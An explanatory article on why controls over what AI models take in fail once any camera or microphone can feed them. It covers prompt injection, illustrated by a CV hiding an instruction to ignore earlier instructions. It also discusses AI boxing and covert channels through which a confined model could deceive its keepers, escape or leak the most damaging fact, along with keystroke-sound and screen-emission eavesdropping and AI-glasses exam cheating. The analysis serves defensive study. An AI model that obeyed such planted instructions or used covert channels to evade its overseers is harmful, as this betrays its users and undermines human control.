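# The limits of input controls when any camera or microphone can feed an AI model

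## What does it mean to control what an AI model can take in?

An input control is a safeguard that blocks, filters or limits what reaches an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Employers use one when they forbid staff to paste confidential files into chatbots, and AI companies use one when they screen users' requests. Some researchers have also proposed confining very capable systems and cutting them off from news of the outside world. These controls act on one or more input channels, the routes by which information reaches a model: typed text, files, images, sound, and the results returned when a model uses a tool such as a web search. When models accepted only text, someone had to type, paste or upload the input, and a safeguard could monitor that step. Multimodal models also take in images, sound or video, so a user can give them the text of a printed page by photographing it with a phone.

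### Training data and context

Information gets into a model at two times. The first is training, when a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the model, and a learning algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it to reduce its errors. These strengths, called weights, are the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Training takes weeks or months. Whatever the model has learned from a document is then spread across the weights, so there is no separate file to delete, and it remains there for every later user.

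A model also takes in material when someone uses it. This material is called context, and it includes much more than the user's question. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for programmers from the maker of the Claude models, also lists the developer's standing instructions, the available tools, outside data and the earlier messages of the conversation. An agent, which Anthropic defines as a model that uses tools by itself in a loop, adds to its own context as it works. It may start with little more than file names and web links, open the ones that look relevant, and write notes that it rereads much later. The person who set the task may never see most of what the model reads.

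Training data and context both count as input because either can make a fact available to the model, and a control on one does nothing about the other. Suppose a firm wants to keep its unreleased price list out of AI models. If the list was on a public web page when a developer gathered training data, a model may have already learned it, and blocking uploads at the office won't undo that. If the list was never public, the model has not learned it, but any employee can attach it to a question and the model will use it immediately. Where a provider trains new models on its users' conversations, one person's context can also become training data for a model that millions of people use.

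### Three aims and their adversaries

People use input controls for at least three purposes, and each has its own adversary.

Someone who wants to keep a secret from every AI model controls the information but none of the models, some of which run on strangers' computers. The person most likely to defeat that control is an insider who is allowed to see the material and may intend no harm. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer, as Senator Grassley (2026) recounted in a letter asking for an explanation. The documents were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automated safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump-appointed cybersecurity chief flagged for sharing internal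 files on ChatGPT* (2026). According to an agency statement in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, CISA blocked ChatGPT by default but gave some employees, including Gottumukkala, a temporary exception. On that account, the block failed only where the agency had made an exception. An alert could start an investigation but could not retrieve the documents, and Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, about removing them.

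A company that offers a model to the public is concerned more narrowly with what reaches that one model. It controls the model and the software around it, but it has to accept input from strangers. An outside attacker may be a user who asks for help with a crime, or someone who never uses the system but plants instructions in material the model will read, which is called prompt injection. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow it.

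SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which an attacker types commands into a form meant for data. Engineers can reliably prevent it by making the database engine treat everything in a given slot as data. Language models have no such slot, because they predict the next token, a fragment of text, from everything that came before, and instructions and data sit together in that sequence. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. That is a judgement about how present models work, not a proof, but it explains why this second use of input controls is hard even before pictures and sound are involved.

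Boxing means confining an AI system by restricting its contact with the outside world, and it treats the model itself as the adversary. Some versions would also keep the model from knowing such things as who runs it or what the world beyond its computer is like. A system that knows little about its keepers has less to use in deceiving them or planning an escape. Here the keepers control nearly everything the model takes in, including the training data and every message. But to get useful work from the system, they have to tell it something, and it can draw conclusions from what they tell it. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that sealing such a system would mean stopping information from leaking in as well as out.

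The parties also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. If a chatbot answers one harmful request in ten thousand, its operator can work to lower that rate. The owner of a short secret is in a worse position, because a single photograph may capture all of it and nobody can recall the copies.

### The analog hole

Film studios ran into this problem with sensors a generation ago, when they sold films on encrypted DVDs that only an authorised player could read. The player has to turn the data into a picture and sound, which a second machine can record. *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002), from the studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), defines the "analog hole" as the gap that appears when protected digital content loses its protection by becoming an analog signal (a continuously varying one, such as light, sound or the voltage on a cable) and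 is then converted back to digital form. The industry hoped to close the hole with recording devices that would detect a hidden mark in the film and respond to it. According to the MPAA's *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002), this plan needed a government mandate on all analog-to-digital converters.

Stronger encryption would not have helped, because films exist for people to see and hear, and a camera or microphone can generally pick up whatever a person can see or hear. The same is true of most documents at work. Capture here means recording, in a form a model can read, something that a person or sensor can perceive, such as by photographing a screen.

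Text is harder to protect this way than film. A camcorder copy of a film looks worse than the original, and some viewers will pay for the better version, but a legible photograph of a page preserves all the words. Text can also be quicker to copy. A pirate needs two hours of footage to copy a film, while smart glasses can capture an exam question in a single image.

Computer scientists had noticed the underlying limit well before DVDs. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished deciding who may have a piece of information from the harder task of keeping some control over it afterwards, which they called putting strings on information. Their example was a taxpayer who gives income figures to a tax adviser and does not want them passed to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found few computer systems that attempted this, and none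 that did it fully. One, called ADEPT, labelled each new file with the highest classification of anything that went into it. Such a label can follow data from file to file inside the machine, but a photograph of the monitor includes it only if it happens to be in the frame, and even then the label cannot restrict how the photograph is used.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of how information escapes from a sealed program. It describes a customer who runs a program, the "service", that belongs to someone else and gives it confidential data to work on. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from passing that data to its owner. This is difficult partly because a leak leaves little trace. The customer can complain about wrong answers, but a service that leaks data may appear to work normally.

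Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three groups. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an unconfined program can read, such as a file in the service owner's directory. Legitimate channels exist to carry information to the owner. The standard example is the bill, since a dishonest service can hide data in the amount it charges. Restricting the form of the bill can cut this leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. Covert channels are not intended for communication. For example, a service might alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while the owner's program, running on the same machine, measures the changes in system performance. The signal is faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will still transmit the data reliably as long as the effect on performance is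 not zero, though the rate may be very low.

Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer works out the bill, and the owner of the service accepts or rejects the job. For covert channels, the operating system would have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity to match the visible behaviour the customer had specified. Lampson warned that this could be very inefficient. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels reduces performance unreasonably. Lampson also suggested a less demanding option, which is to tolerate a covert channel and cap how much it can carry. A cap is less reassuring when the sender is an intelligent agent,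 because such a sender can use the few remaining bits to reveal the most damaging fact, as Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*.

Lampson was concerned with information leaking out of a program, so his vocabulary needs some adjusting to describe controls on what a model takes in. The legitimate channels into a model include the typed prompt, the uploaded file and the search result. The inward counterpart of a covert channel is any feature of the input that nobody meant as a message. Anthropic gives a harmless example in which an agent looking through a folder can guess how complex the work is from file sizes and which files matter from timestamps. In Lampson's covert channels, a program deliberately encoded data for a partner who knew the code. A model can infer information from timestamps without anyone having encoded it, so a defender who looks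 only for suspicious senders will miss this kind of leak.

### The completeness condition

An input control works only if it blocks every path from the information to the model. A path is the full series of steps by which information reaches the model, ending with an input channel. For example, a confidential design on an engineer's screen could reach a model through the clipboard, an email to a supplier who uploads it, or a phone camera pointed at the monitor. A transcription app could also pick up the dimensions if someone reads them aloud in a meeting. A control blocks a path if it prevents any one step, and some steps are shared by many paths. If the design never appears on a screen, no camera in the room can capture it from there.

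Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar requirement for computer systems, called complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority. This is at least conceivable inside a computer. They describe hardware that every memory reference by a program must pass through, so one small mechanism can check them all. A room has no equivalent mechanism between its screens and the cameras people carry.

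Even with such a checkpoint, it is difficult to show that a control is complete. Saltzer and Schroeder called security a "negative kind of requirement" because its goal is that something should never happen, and proving this requires showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Lampson likewise doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An incomplete control can still prevent accidents and make attacks harder, but it cannot support the claim that the model does not have the information.

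A little arithmetic shows how fast small gaps add up. Suppose ten paths lead from a secret to some model, each has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, and the leaks are independent of one another. (The 2% is only for illustration.) Any one path stays closed with probability 0.98, and all ten stay closed with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

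To bring the total back down to 2%, the owner would have to cut the risk on each path to about 0.2%.

Independence is often a poor assumption. Suppose each of the ten paths has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year. If they all depend on the same careless employee, they may leak together or not at all, and then the chance of at least one leak is just 2%. If no two ever leak in the same year, the chance is 20%. Every other pattern gives a figure between these two. Shared causes therefore make at least one leak less likely across separate paths, but they make a leak more likely when a single path has several safeguards in sequence. Two filters that each miss 2% of what they should catch will together miss 0.04% if their failures are independent, but the full 2% if they miss the same things.

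These calculations suit accidents better than attacks, because an attacker looks for the weakest path. If one of ten paths is unprotected, securing the other nine won't stop the attacker.

Each sensor that can see or hear the information, and whose recordings can reach a model, adds a path for a leak. If each path has a 2% chance of leaking the information and the paths are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% with twenty paths and about 64% with fifty. Real sensors are seldom independent. The risks from an employee's phone and camera glasses both depend on that employee's habits and intentions, so the glasses usually add less risk than an independent sensor would. However, adding the glasses cannot lower the total risk, and a rule that bans only phones does not cover them.

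## What can models now read from screens, photographs and sound?

A camera or microphone can get information into a model only if the model can interpret the recording. Current models can usually read printed pages and computer screens and understand clear speech. For fainter signals, such as the sound of typing, the known successes come from programs built specifically for that task.

### How an image becomes input

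A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token of text, so software has to turn the grid into vectors of the same kind. It first cuts the image into small squares called patches. Claude's patches are 28 pixels on a side, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for programmers. An image of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels gives 36 patches across and 36 down, or 1,296 in all.

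Each patch holds 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers. In the usual design, the model multiplies these by a table of learned weights, W, and adds a vector that marks where the patch sat in the image:

patch vector = W × (the patch's 2,352 numbers) + position vector

A part of the model called the vision encoder then compares the patches with one another, so it can combine the halves of a letter split between two patches. The resulting vectors join those for the user's typed words in one sequence, and the same layers process both.

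Developers choose different patch sizes. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* uses 32-pixel patches, so an image 1,024 pixels square gives 1,024 patches. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a model that cuts an image of that size into 4,096 patches, then merges them into 256 vectors. Images are also cheap to process. A 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image costs about half a US cent at Claude Opus 5.5's price.

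No step converts the picture into typed characters before the model receives it. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model with 36 layers, words drawn in an image become decodable as words only from layer 24. A filter that searches the typed prompt for a forbidden word therefore cannot detect that word in an image.

### Clean files and photographed pages

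OmniDocBench is a standard test of document reading. Version 1.5 has 1,355 pages from academic papers, books, handwritten notes, financial reports and other documents, and a model has to return each page's text, tables and formulas. The overall score, out of 100, averages its accuracy on the three. Most of the pages are clean digital files, so the score alone is weak evidence of how well a model can read a monitor through a phone camera.

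Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, reproduced every one of those pages in five ways. They scanned printed copies, photographed others that they had folded or crumpled, photographed the pages on screens, and took more photographs in bad light and from tilted angles. The screens ranged from office monitors to phones, and the bad light included shadows and the glare of a flashlight. Because each of the 6,775 images matches a clean original, any drop in the score comes from the capture. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (2026) gives scores for the same models on both sets:

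| Model | Clean files | All five captures | Photo of a screen | Tilted photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 94.50 | 92.05 | 91.76 | 91.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.33 | 89.24 | 88.86 | 89.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.15 | 88.90 | 89.27 | 86.56 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 87.01 | 73.99 | 75.31 | 63.01 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 86.73 | 64.45 | 66.89 | 37.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.50 | 78.66 | 76.75 | 75.00 |

The best models now read photographs of documents about as well as the files themselves. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 1.5 points when it read a photographed screen instead of the file, and Qwen3-VL-235B lost nothing. But a good score on files doesn't guarantee a good score on photographs. PP-StructureV3, an older kind of system that chains separate programs for layout and text, beat GPT-5.2 on clean files but lost 20 points on screens and almost 49 on tilted pages.

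The general models in the table date from 2025, and the leading scores have since risen. The SeerRay Team's *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (September 2026) gives scores of 95.24 for the five captures together and 94.47 for photographs of screens. The best model in the table scored about the same on the clean files. Xiaomi-OCR-0 has 0.8 billion weights, so it can run on an ordinary laptop, where no AI company would see the pages it reads.

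These scores are for legible photographs, because Cui and colleagues retook any that were too blurred to read. They kept ordinary noise and moiré, the wavy bands that appear when a camera photographs a screen. They also work at Baidu, which makes the PaddleOCR models. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) provides a harder set, with photographs of crumpled prints and of screens with reflections. The best score the SeerRay Team lists for this set is 88.53, by TeleOCR. The team's own model scored 87.94, and about 12% of characters needed correcting, compared with 3% on a separate set of clean pages.

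A reader can follow a paragraph with a few wrong letters, but account numbers and addresses leave less room for error, and one wrong digit makes a bank account number useless. The SeerRay Team also tested Xiaomi-OCR-0 on 1,655 document photographs and app screenshots, counting a field as correct only if it matched exactly. The model got 81% on passports and 78% on identity cards in chat screenshots, but only 46% on addresses.

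### How small the letters can be

Shi measured how legibility depends on text size by showing Qwen3-VL-8B passages at different resolutions and asking questions about them. The model recognised the answer in 49% of the images when characters were 9 pixels tall, and in 86% when they were 15 pixels tall. It did not always use the text it recognised. At 15 pixels, it answered 64% of the questions correctly from the image, but 79% when Shi gave it its own transcript of that image. Answers from the image did not catch up until characters were 24 pixels tall, when 81% were correct.

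A rough calculation shows how these sizes relate to distance. Suppose an A4 page, 297 millimetres tall, fills the long side of a photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels. Each millimetre gets 2,000 ÷ 297 ≈ 6.7 pixels, so 10-point type, about 3.5 millimetres high, is about 24 pixels tall. The type shrinks to about 16 pixels if the camera is one and a half times as far away, and to fewer than 10 if it is two and a half times as far.

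Those distances are easy to extend, because many phone cameras record far more than 2,000 pixels along the long side and a zoom lens helps too. Claude's software shrinks large images, which can limit the gain. According to Anthropic, a 3,840 by 2,160 screenshot becomes 2,576 by 1,449 on recent models. The user can avoid most of that loss by cropping the picture or sending it in pieces.

The gap between recognising text and using it is also closing. On a smaller set of 90 questions, Shi found a gap of 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and none for Gemini 4. Models that reason in writing before they answer tend to copy out the relevant passage, which has much the same effect as working from a transcript.

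### Text stored as images

Some developers now turn text into pictures because a picture of a page can take up fewer tokens than the words on it. The compression ratio is the number of text tokens divided by the number of image tokens, so a page of 1,000 text tokens that fits into 100 image tokens has a ratio of 10.

Wei and colleagues tested how accurately DeepSeek-OCR, a model whose weights anyone can download, reads images of 100 English pages containing 600 to 1,300 text tokens each. It reproduced about 97% of the text correctly when there were fewer than 10 text tokens per image token, and about 60% when there were about 20, though the 60% figure comes from only four pages. With 100 image tokens per page, accuracy fell from 98.5% on the shortest pages to 87.1% on the longest.

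Some of that accuracy came from guessing words from their context. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) corrupted the words and sentences on the page so that context no longer helped to predict them, and DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Older recognition programs, which handle a page in separate steps, lost much less accuracy. A model of this type can therefore fill a blurred patch with fluent text that was never on the page. Passwords, part numbers and laboratory codes are the most prone to this error because the surrounding text gives few clues to them. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude may make things up when an image is rotated, low-quality or under 200 pixels in size.

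Later systems lose less information by enlarging parts of a document after a first scan. *FocusVTC* (Zhong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to scan a whole document at low resolution and then enlarge the parts it needs. On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, it scored 87.4 with the input compressed 2.9 times. Glyph, an earlier system that reads every page at one fixed resolution, scored 57.5 with the input compressed 3.0 times. On another long-text test, FocusVTC scored 56.40, slightly above the 55.86 scored by the model it was built from, which was given the plain text.

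Shi's method has the model write out the useful pages, then answer from what it wrote. At a ratio of 5, this raised accuracy on long documents from 27.7% to 54.8%, close to the 58.5% the same model reached with the original text.

The compression ratio alone doesn't reliably show how much information survives. According to *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026), ratios of 3 to 20 are common, but the same compression helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) cites several more studies that cast doubt on the gains, including one in which agents behaved differently once they read their own history as images. The technique is still new, but a developer's own software can already use it to give a model thousands of words as images.

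### Working a computer by sight

Screenshots are easier for models to read than photographs because they don't pass through a camera. Models can also use them to operate a computer. A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, clicks or types, and then receives another. It can work with any program a person can see, including one that blocks copying and exporting.

The usual test is *OSWorld*, which sets 369 tasks in ordinary web and desktop programs on a real computer system and checks the results automatically. When it appeared in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a revised version by August 2026. That run used no coding shortcuts and no accessibility data (the hidden text description of a screen that programs supply to screen readers), so the model had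 to rely on the picture.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the test, describes the tasks as simple but realistic. *OSWorld2.0*, a successor from June 2026, has much longer tasks. It reports that agents rarely had trouble with basic control of the screen, but they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through and didn't check their work. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it at about 40 minutes a task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the company has since released a newer version. These agents still fail mostly because of poor planning and memory, so small changes to how a screen looks would probably not stop them.

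### Where a photograph was taken

A photograph can also reveal facts that nobody wrote down, such as where it was taken. Phones often store a picture's coordinates in its metadata, and users can remove them. According to Anthropic, Claude never receives image metadata, so any location it works out comes from what the image shows, including signs, buildings, plants and road markings.

*GeoContext* (2026) tested five models on photographs, each paired with a hint: a reference point some distance from the true location. Claude Opus 5 named a place within a kilometre of the true location in 52.6% of trials, Gemini Flash in 51.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 25.0%. Opus 5 and Gemini Flash repeated the hint in only 12% and 19% of their answers, respectively, so most of their answers were not copies of it. But the hint narrowed the search, and someone using these models on a photograph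 with no context would get worse results.

Scores are lower without a hint. On Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 internet photographs, *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, a general model from late 2025, located 37.8% of the pictures to within 25 kilometres. *SpotAgent* (2026), a system built for this task, located slightly more, 40.4%, to within that distance and 14.1% to within one kilometre. Both results may overstate the systems' ability, because *Pinpoint* (2026), which leads on standard sets of this kind, warns that they may not show how well a method copes with new photographs. Some pictures, such as one of a blank office wall, may contain no clue to their location.

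### Speech

A microphone measures air pressure many thousands of times a second. Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 16,000 measurements a second and handles 30 seconds at a time. Every hundredth of a second, the software measures the sound's strength in each of 80 frequency bands. This produces a spectrogram with 3,000 columns, which the model condenses into 1,500 vectors. Some multimodal models take such vectors directly, alongside text. Other products run a separate speech recogniser first and pass on only the transcript, which omits tone of voice and background noise.

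In OpenAI's 2022 tests, Whisper got about 3% of the words wrong on clearly read audiobooks. On recordings of meetings, it got about 17% wrong when the speakers wore headsets and about 36% wrong from a single microphone further away. Newer systems do better, but these differences show how much distance, echo and overlapping voices matter. A transcript with 36% of the words wrong usually leaves the topic of a meeting clear but loses many names and figures.

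### Typing sounds and screen emissions

Security researchers have long studied emanations, the unintended physical signals that reveal what a device is doing. Each key on a keyboard sounds slightly different, and in 2004 Asonov and Agrawal showed that a neural network could tell the keys apart, according to the thesis *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026). *RadKey* (2026) reports that the first demonstration was 79% accurate from one metre. Later studies exceeded 90%, some of them with compressed audio. *RadKey* describes the assumptions and training requirements of this work as still questionable in realistic settings.

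Many earlier attacks that recover typing from sound needed recordings from the target keyboard with each keystroke labelled. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, avoided the need for labels by combining the sounds with a language model's estimates of which letter sequences are plausible. Their accuracy often exceeded 0.9 after about 150 to 250 keystrokes, roughly 25 to 40 English words. They tested a microphone about three metres away on the same desk, a contact microphone on the far side of a wall, and the background audio of online meetings. The online meeting is the most ordinary of these cases, because the typist has switched the microphone on. A short random password would give the method far fewer keystrokes and predictable letter sequences than a page of prose.

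These systems were built specifically to turn keystroke sounds into letters. Their success does not show that Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra could do the same with the raw recording. General models have so far helped in a different way. *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* (2025), for example, uses a language model to correct the "typos" in a recogniser's output. In *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models*, Park, Ayati and Cai (2025) used networks designed for general image recognition, but applied them only to keystrokes. The networks improved on earlier results by 5.0% for phone recordings and 5.9% for Zoom calls.

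Monitors and their cables give off weak radio waves, and in the 1980s Wim van Eck publicly showed that a receiver could use them to reconstruct the picture on the screen. *Deep-TEMPEST* (2024) applied the idea to HDMI, the common digital video cable, by combining a radio receiver with a neural network trained to restore the text on the screen. An attacker would need that equipment and a strong enough signal, and some organisations try to block the signal by shielding their buildings.

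### How literally to take "any sensor"

A general model can use a sensor's output only in a form the model accepts. Claude accepts still images in four common file formats, but not raw radio measurements. Deep-TEMPEST, however, turns such measurements into a picture of a screen, and any model that reads screenshots can read that picture if it is sharp enough. Keystroke recognisers produce text, which models can also read. With suitable converters, a model can therefore use many more sensors than its list of file types suggests.

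In the keystroke and HDMI studies, researchers built the converters, which took expertise, equipment and often training data. An agent that writes and runs code might take over part of that work, though this is a guess about future tools. No converter can recover what the sensor never picked up. A camera outside a closed room can't record a page inside it, and a photograph in which the letters are two pixels tall doesn't preserve most of the words.

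Almost any ordinary camera, including those in recent phones, webcams and camera glasses, can record a legible page if it is close enough and has a clear view. A small model on a laptop can then turn the picture into text. Ordinary microphones are nearly as reliable for nearby speech but do worse across a noisy room. Reading typing sounds or radio emissions still requires a specialist, so these methods matter mainly to people whose secrets are worth that effort.

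## What happens when anyone can photograph protected information?

Many organisations protect confidential information with software that blocks copying on the computer, but this software cannot stop someone from photographing the screen with a separate camera. The alternative is to control the room by keeping cameras out or watching for them. Recent trade-secret and exam cases have tested both approaches.

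### What software can block

Companies use data-loss prevention software to keep confidential material from leaving their computers. It runs on each employee's machine, or where the company's network meets the internet, and inspects material when someone tries to move it. It may look for a "confidential" label on a file, a pattern such as a valid card number, or text that matches a stored fingerprint of a known document. When it finds a match, it can block an upload or prevent someone from pasting the text into a chatbot's web page. It can also allow the transfer and alert the security team.

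A screenshot can get past some of these checks because it turns text into pixels, so some programs block screenshots too. Windows assembles the picture on the monitor from all the open windows, and a program can have its window left out of any copy that Windows gives to other software. The user still sees the window, but the screenshot shows a blank area. In 2025 Microsoft announced an option like this for confidential meetings in Teams, its video-call program. Anyone who tries to capture the meeting gets a black rectangle, and people whose devices cannot enforce the block can only listen.

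The messaging app Signal adopted a similar block in May 2025 in response to Recall, a Windows feature that saves pictures of the screen every few seconds so the user can search them later. Recall could have kept a copy of messages that the sender had set to disappear. Signal turned the block on by default on Windows 11 but lets users switch it off, because it might interfere with screen readers and magnifiers. The setting protects only the user's own computer, so if one person in a conversation switches it off, Recall can save both sides.

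These blocks work well against accidents and automatic copying. They cannot close the analog hole, because a phone's camera records the light from the monitor without going through the computer. Microsoft warns in its documentation for programmers that the Windows setting does not guarantee protection, and gives a photograph of the screen as an example. An employer can disable the cameras on phones it manages, but not on a visitor's phone.

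### The TSMC photographs

A former employee of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the world's most advanced computer chips, used a phone camera to obtain some details of the company's 2-nanometre process. The process is a recent generation of TSMC's manufacturing methods, and its details are among Taiwan's most closely guarded industrial secrets.

Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary, which supplies TSMC with equipment. In August 2023 Chen met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in an external meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. According to court findings reported by the news site Domino Theory, Wu opened a file of 2-nanometre secrets on a work laptop and let Chen photograph it. In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, opened a file remotely from home and let Chen photograph it. A third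 employee, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to enter the company database and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2-nanometre.

Prosecutors said Chen Li-ming wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon, and win more of TSMC's business. Press counts of the photographs vary. Soon after the arrests, TechNode reported more than 700, citing the Chinese trade site Icsmart.

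TSMC found irregularities through an internal investigation and reported them on July 8, 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). That was almost two years after the first meeting with Wu. Monitoring can record who opened a file, when and from where, even though it cannot detect a camera in front of the screen. Such records did little to stop the early photographs, but they can lead investigators to the people involved.

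On April 27, 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three, and Ko, who had helped to establish the facts, to two. A Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence and a fine. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million, or about US$4.7 million, but may suspend the fine if the company pays the same amount in compensation to TSMC and the treasury. The defendants could appeal.

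Investigators found TSMC material still in the subsidiary's cloud storage. Tokyo Electron said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties. None of these accounts mentions an AI model reading the photographs. The case shows that a trusted employee with a phone can defeat software controls on a laptop, even without multimodal models.

### Glasses and hidden cameras in exams

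A photograph of an exam question helps a candidate cheat only if someone or something can answer the question within minutes. AI glasses do this by connecting a small camera to an AI model through the wearer's phone. Some glasses show the answer on a display in the lens, and others speak it.

Jung (2026), in *AI glasses solve 4 CSAT math questions in 10 seconds*, tried AI glasses made by the Chinese company Rokid on a mock paper for the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), South Korea's university entrance exam. The glasses displayed four correct answers within ten seconds and took less than two to answer a calculus problem. The trial, in a Seoul optician's shop, was short and informal, and the glasses sometimes prompted the user for a better view or stopped responding. They cost 999,000 won (about $750), but one service rents them from 9,900 won a day.

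Cheats had already been using such devices for months. In May, supervisors caught three people wearing AI glasses at certification exams for engineers. *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* (Liu, 2026) reported two incidents at an English test the same month. By October, the agency that runs South Korea's state qualification exams had counted five cases for the year, four with Rokid glasses and one with Meta's. More cases followed at university essay exams.

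In the most damaging case, Han Won-seok, a 34-year-old who came top in the 2026 tax accountant exam, confessed in November to using a miniature camera and generative AI. Han had answered 159 of the 160 first-stage questions correctly in April. The Korea Times' *Arrest warrant hearing held for top scorer in tax accountant exam* (2026) gives Han's account to police of how the system worked. The camera was inside a correction-tape dispenser. A button on a modified calculator made Han's smartphone send the pictures to a laptop at home, where an AI model solved the questions. The answers were sent back to a tiny monitor that Han had in the exam room.

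Jung (2026) reports in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* that none of the four proctors who supervised Han over the two stages noticed anything suspicious. The agency that ran the exam at first found no concrete evidence of cheating. Suspicion grew because Han had posted the scores in an online forum and claimed to have passed by self-study, and tax professionals thought a near-perfect first-stage score was close to impossible. Han also admitted cheating the same way in the first stage of the accountancy exam. A candidate who used the same equipment to get a good but less unusual score, and didn't post it, might never have been suspected.

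### How inspectors recognise AI glasses

AI glasses usually have thicker frames than ordinary glasses because the frames hold a camera, a battery and electronics. The Rokid lenses also have a distinctive reflection. Chung-Ang University's College of Medicine, which banned AI glasses from exam rooms in September 2025, told supervisors to look for unusually thick frames and for candidates who keep touching their glasses.

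South Korea's education ministry assigned someone at each CSAT site to spot AI smart glasses. *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating* (Jung, 2026) reports that 239 of these staff in Seoul trained on examples of different products. Under the procedure it describes, a supervisor who suspected a candidate before the exam would ask them to put their glasses on the desk, and the trained staff member would inspect them. If suspicion arose during a session, staff would wait until it ended to check the glasses, to avoid disturbing the candidate. They could refer difficult cases to the education authorities.

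Manufacturers are making these signs harder to see. Samsung's glasses, unveiled in July 2026, have slim, light frames and no display, and are hard to tell from ordinary glasses (Jung, 2026, *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble*). Metal detectors help little because many ordinary frames contain metal. In a poll by a Korean teachers' union, 82.3% of the middle and high school teachers surveyed said that users of smart glasses would be difficult to identify under existing procedures.

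Slim glasses without a display are less useful in an exam than glasses with one, because the wearer has to speak a request and listen for the reply in a silent room. The lack of a display matters much less to someone stealing documents from an office, who only needs the picture and can ask a model about it later. These glasses may therefore be a bigger problem for employers than for exam boards.

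### What the November exam checks found

Han confessed four days before the 2026 CSAT, and the government added new checks almost daily. Proctors inspected every pair of glasses in every session. They put stickers over shirt buttons, which might hide cameras, and allowed only graphite pencils. Candidates had to hand in all electronic devices, and keeping one counted as cheating even if they never used it. The government also planned to switch off public Wi-Fi at test sites (Bahk, 2026, *Gov't seeks to block public Wi-Fi at college entrance test sites*), but this would not affect a phone's mobile connection.

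The most unusual check used the country's emergency alert system, normally reserved for events such as large earthquakes. An alert makes even a muted phone sound loudly. Kim (2026) explained in *Glasses and shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating* that the alert was meant to expose phones that candidates had kept. An alert cannot expose a camera with no phone inside, but cameras like Han's need a phone to send their pictures. If the alert exposes that phone, the camera cannot send pictures out of the room. Someone can avoid the alert by switching off the phone's radio, but then the phone can use only a model stored on it.

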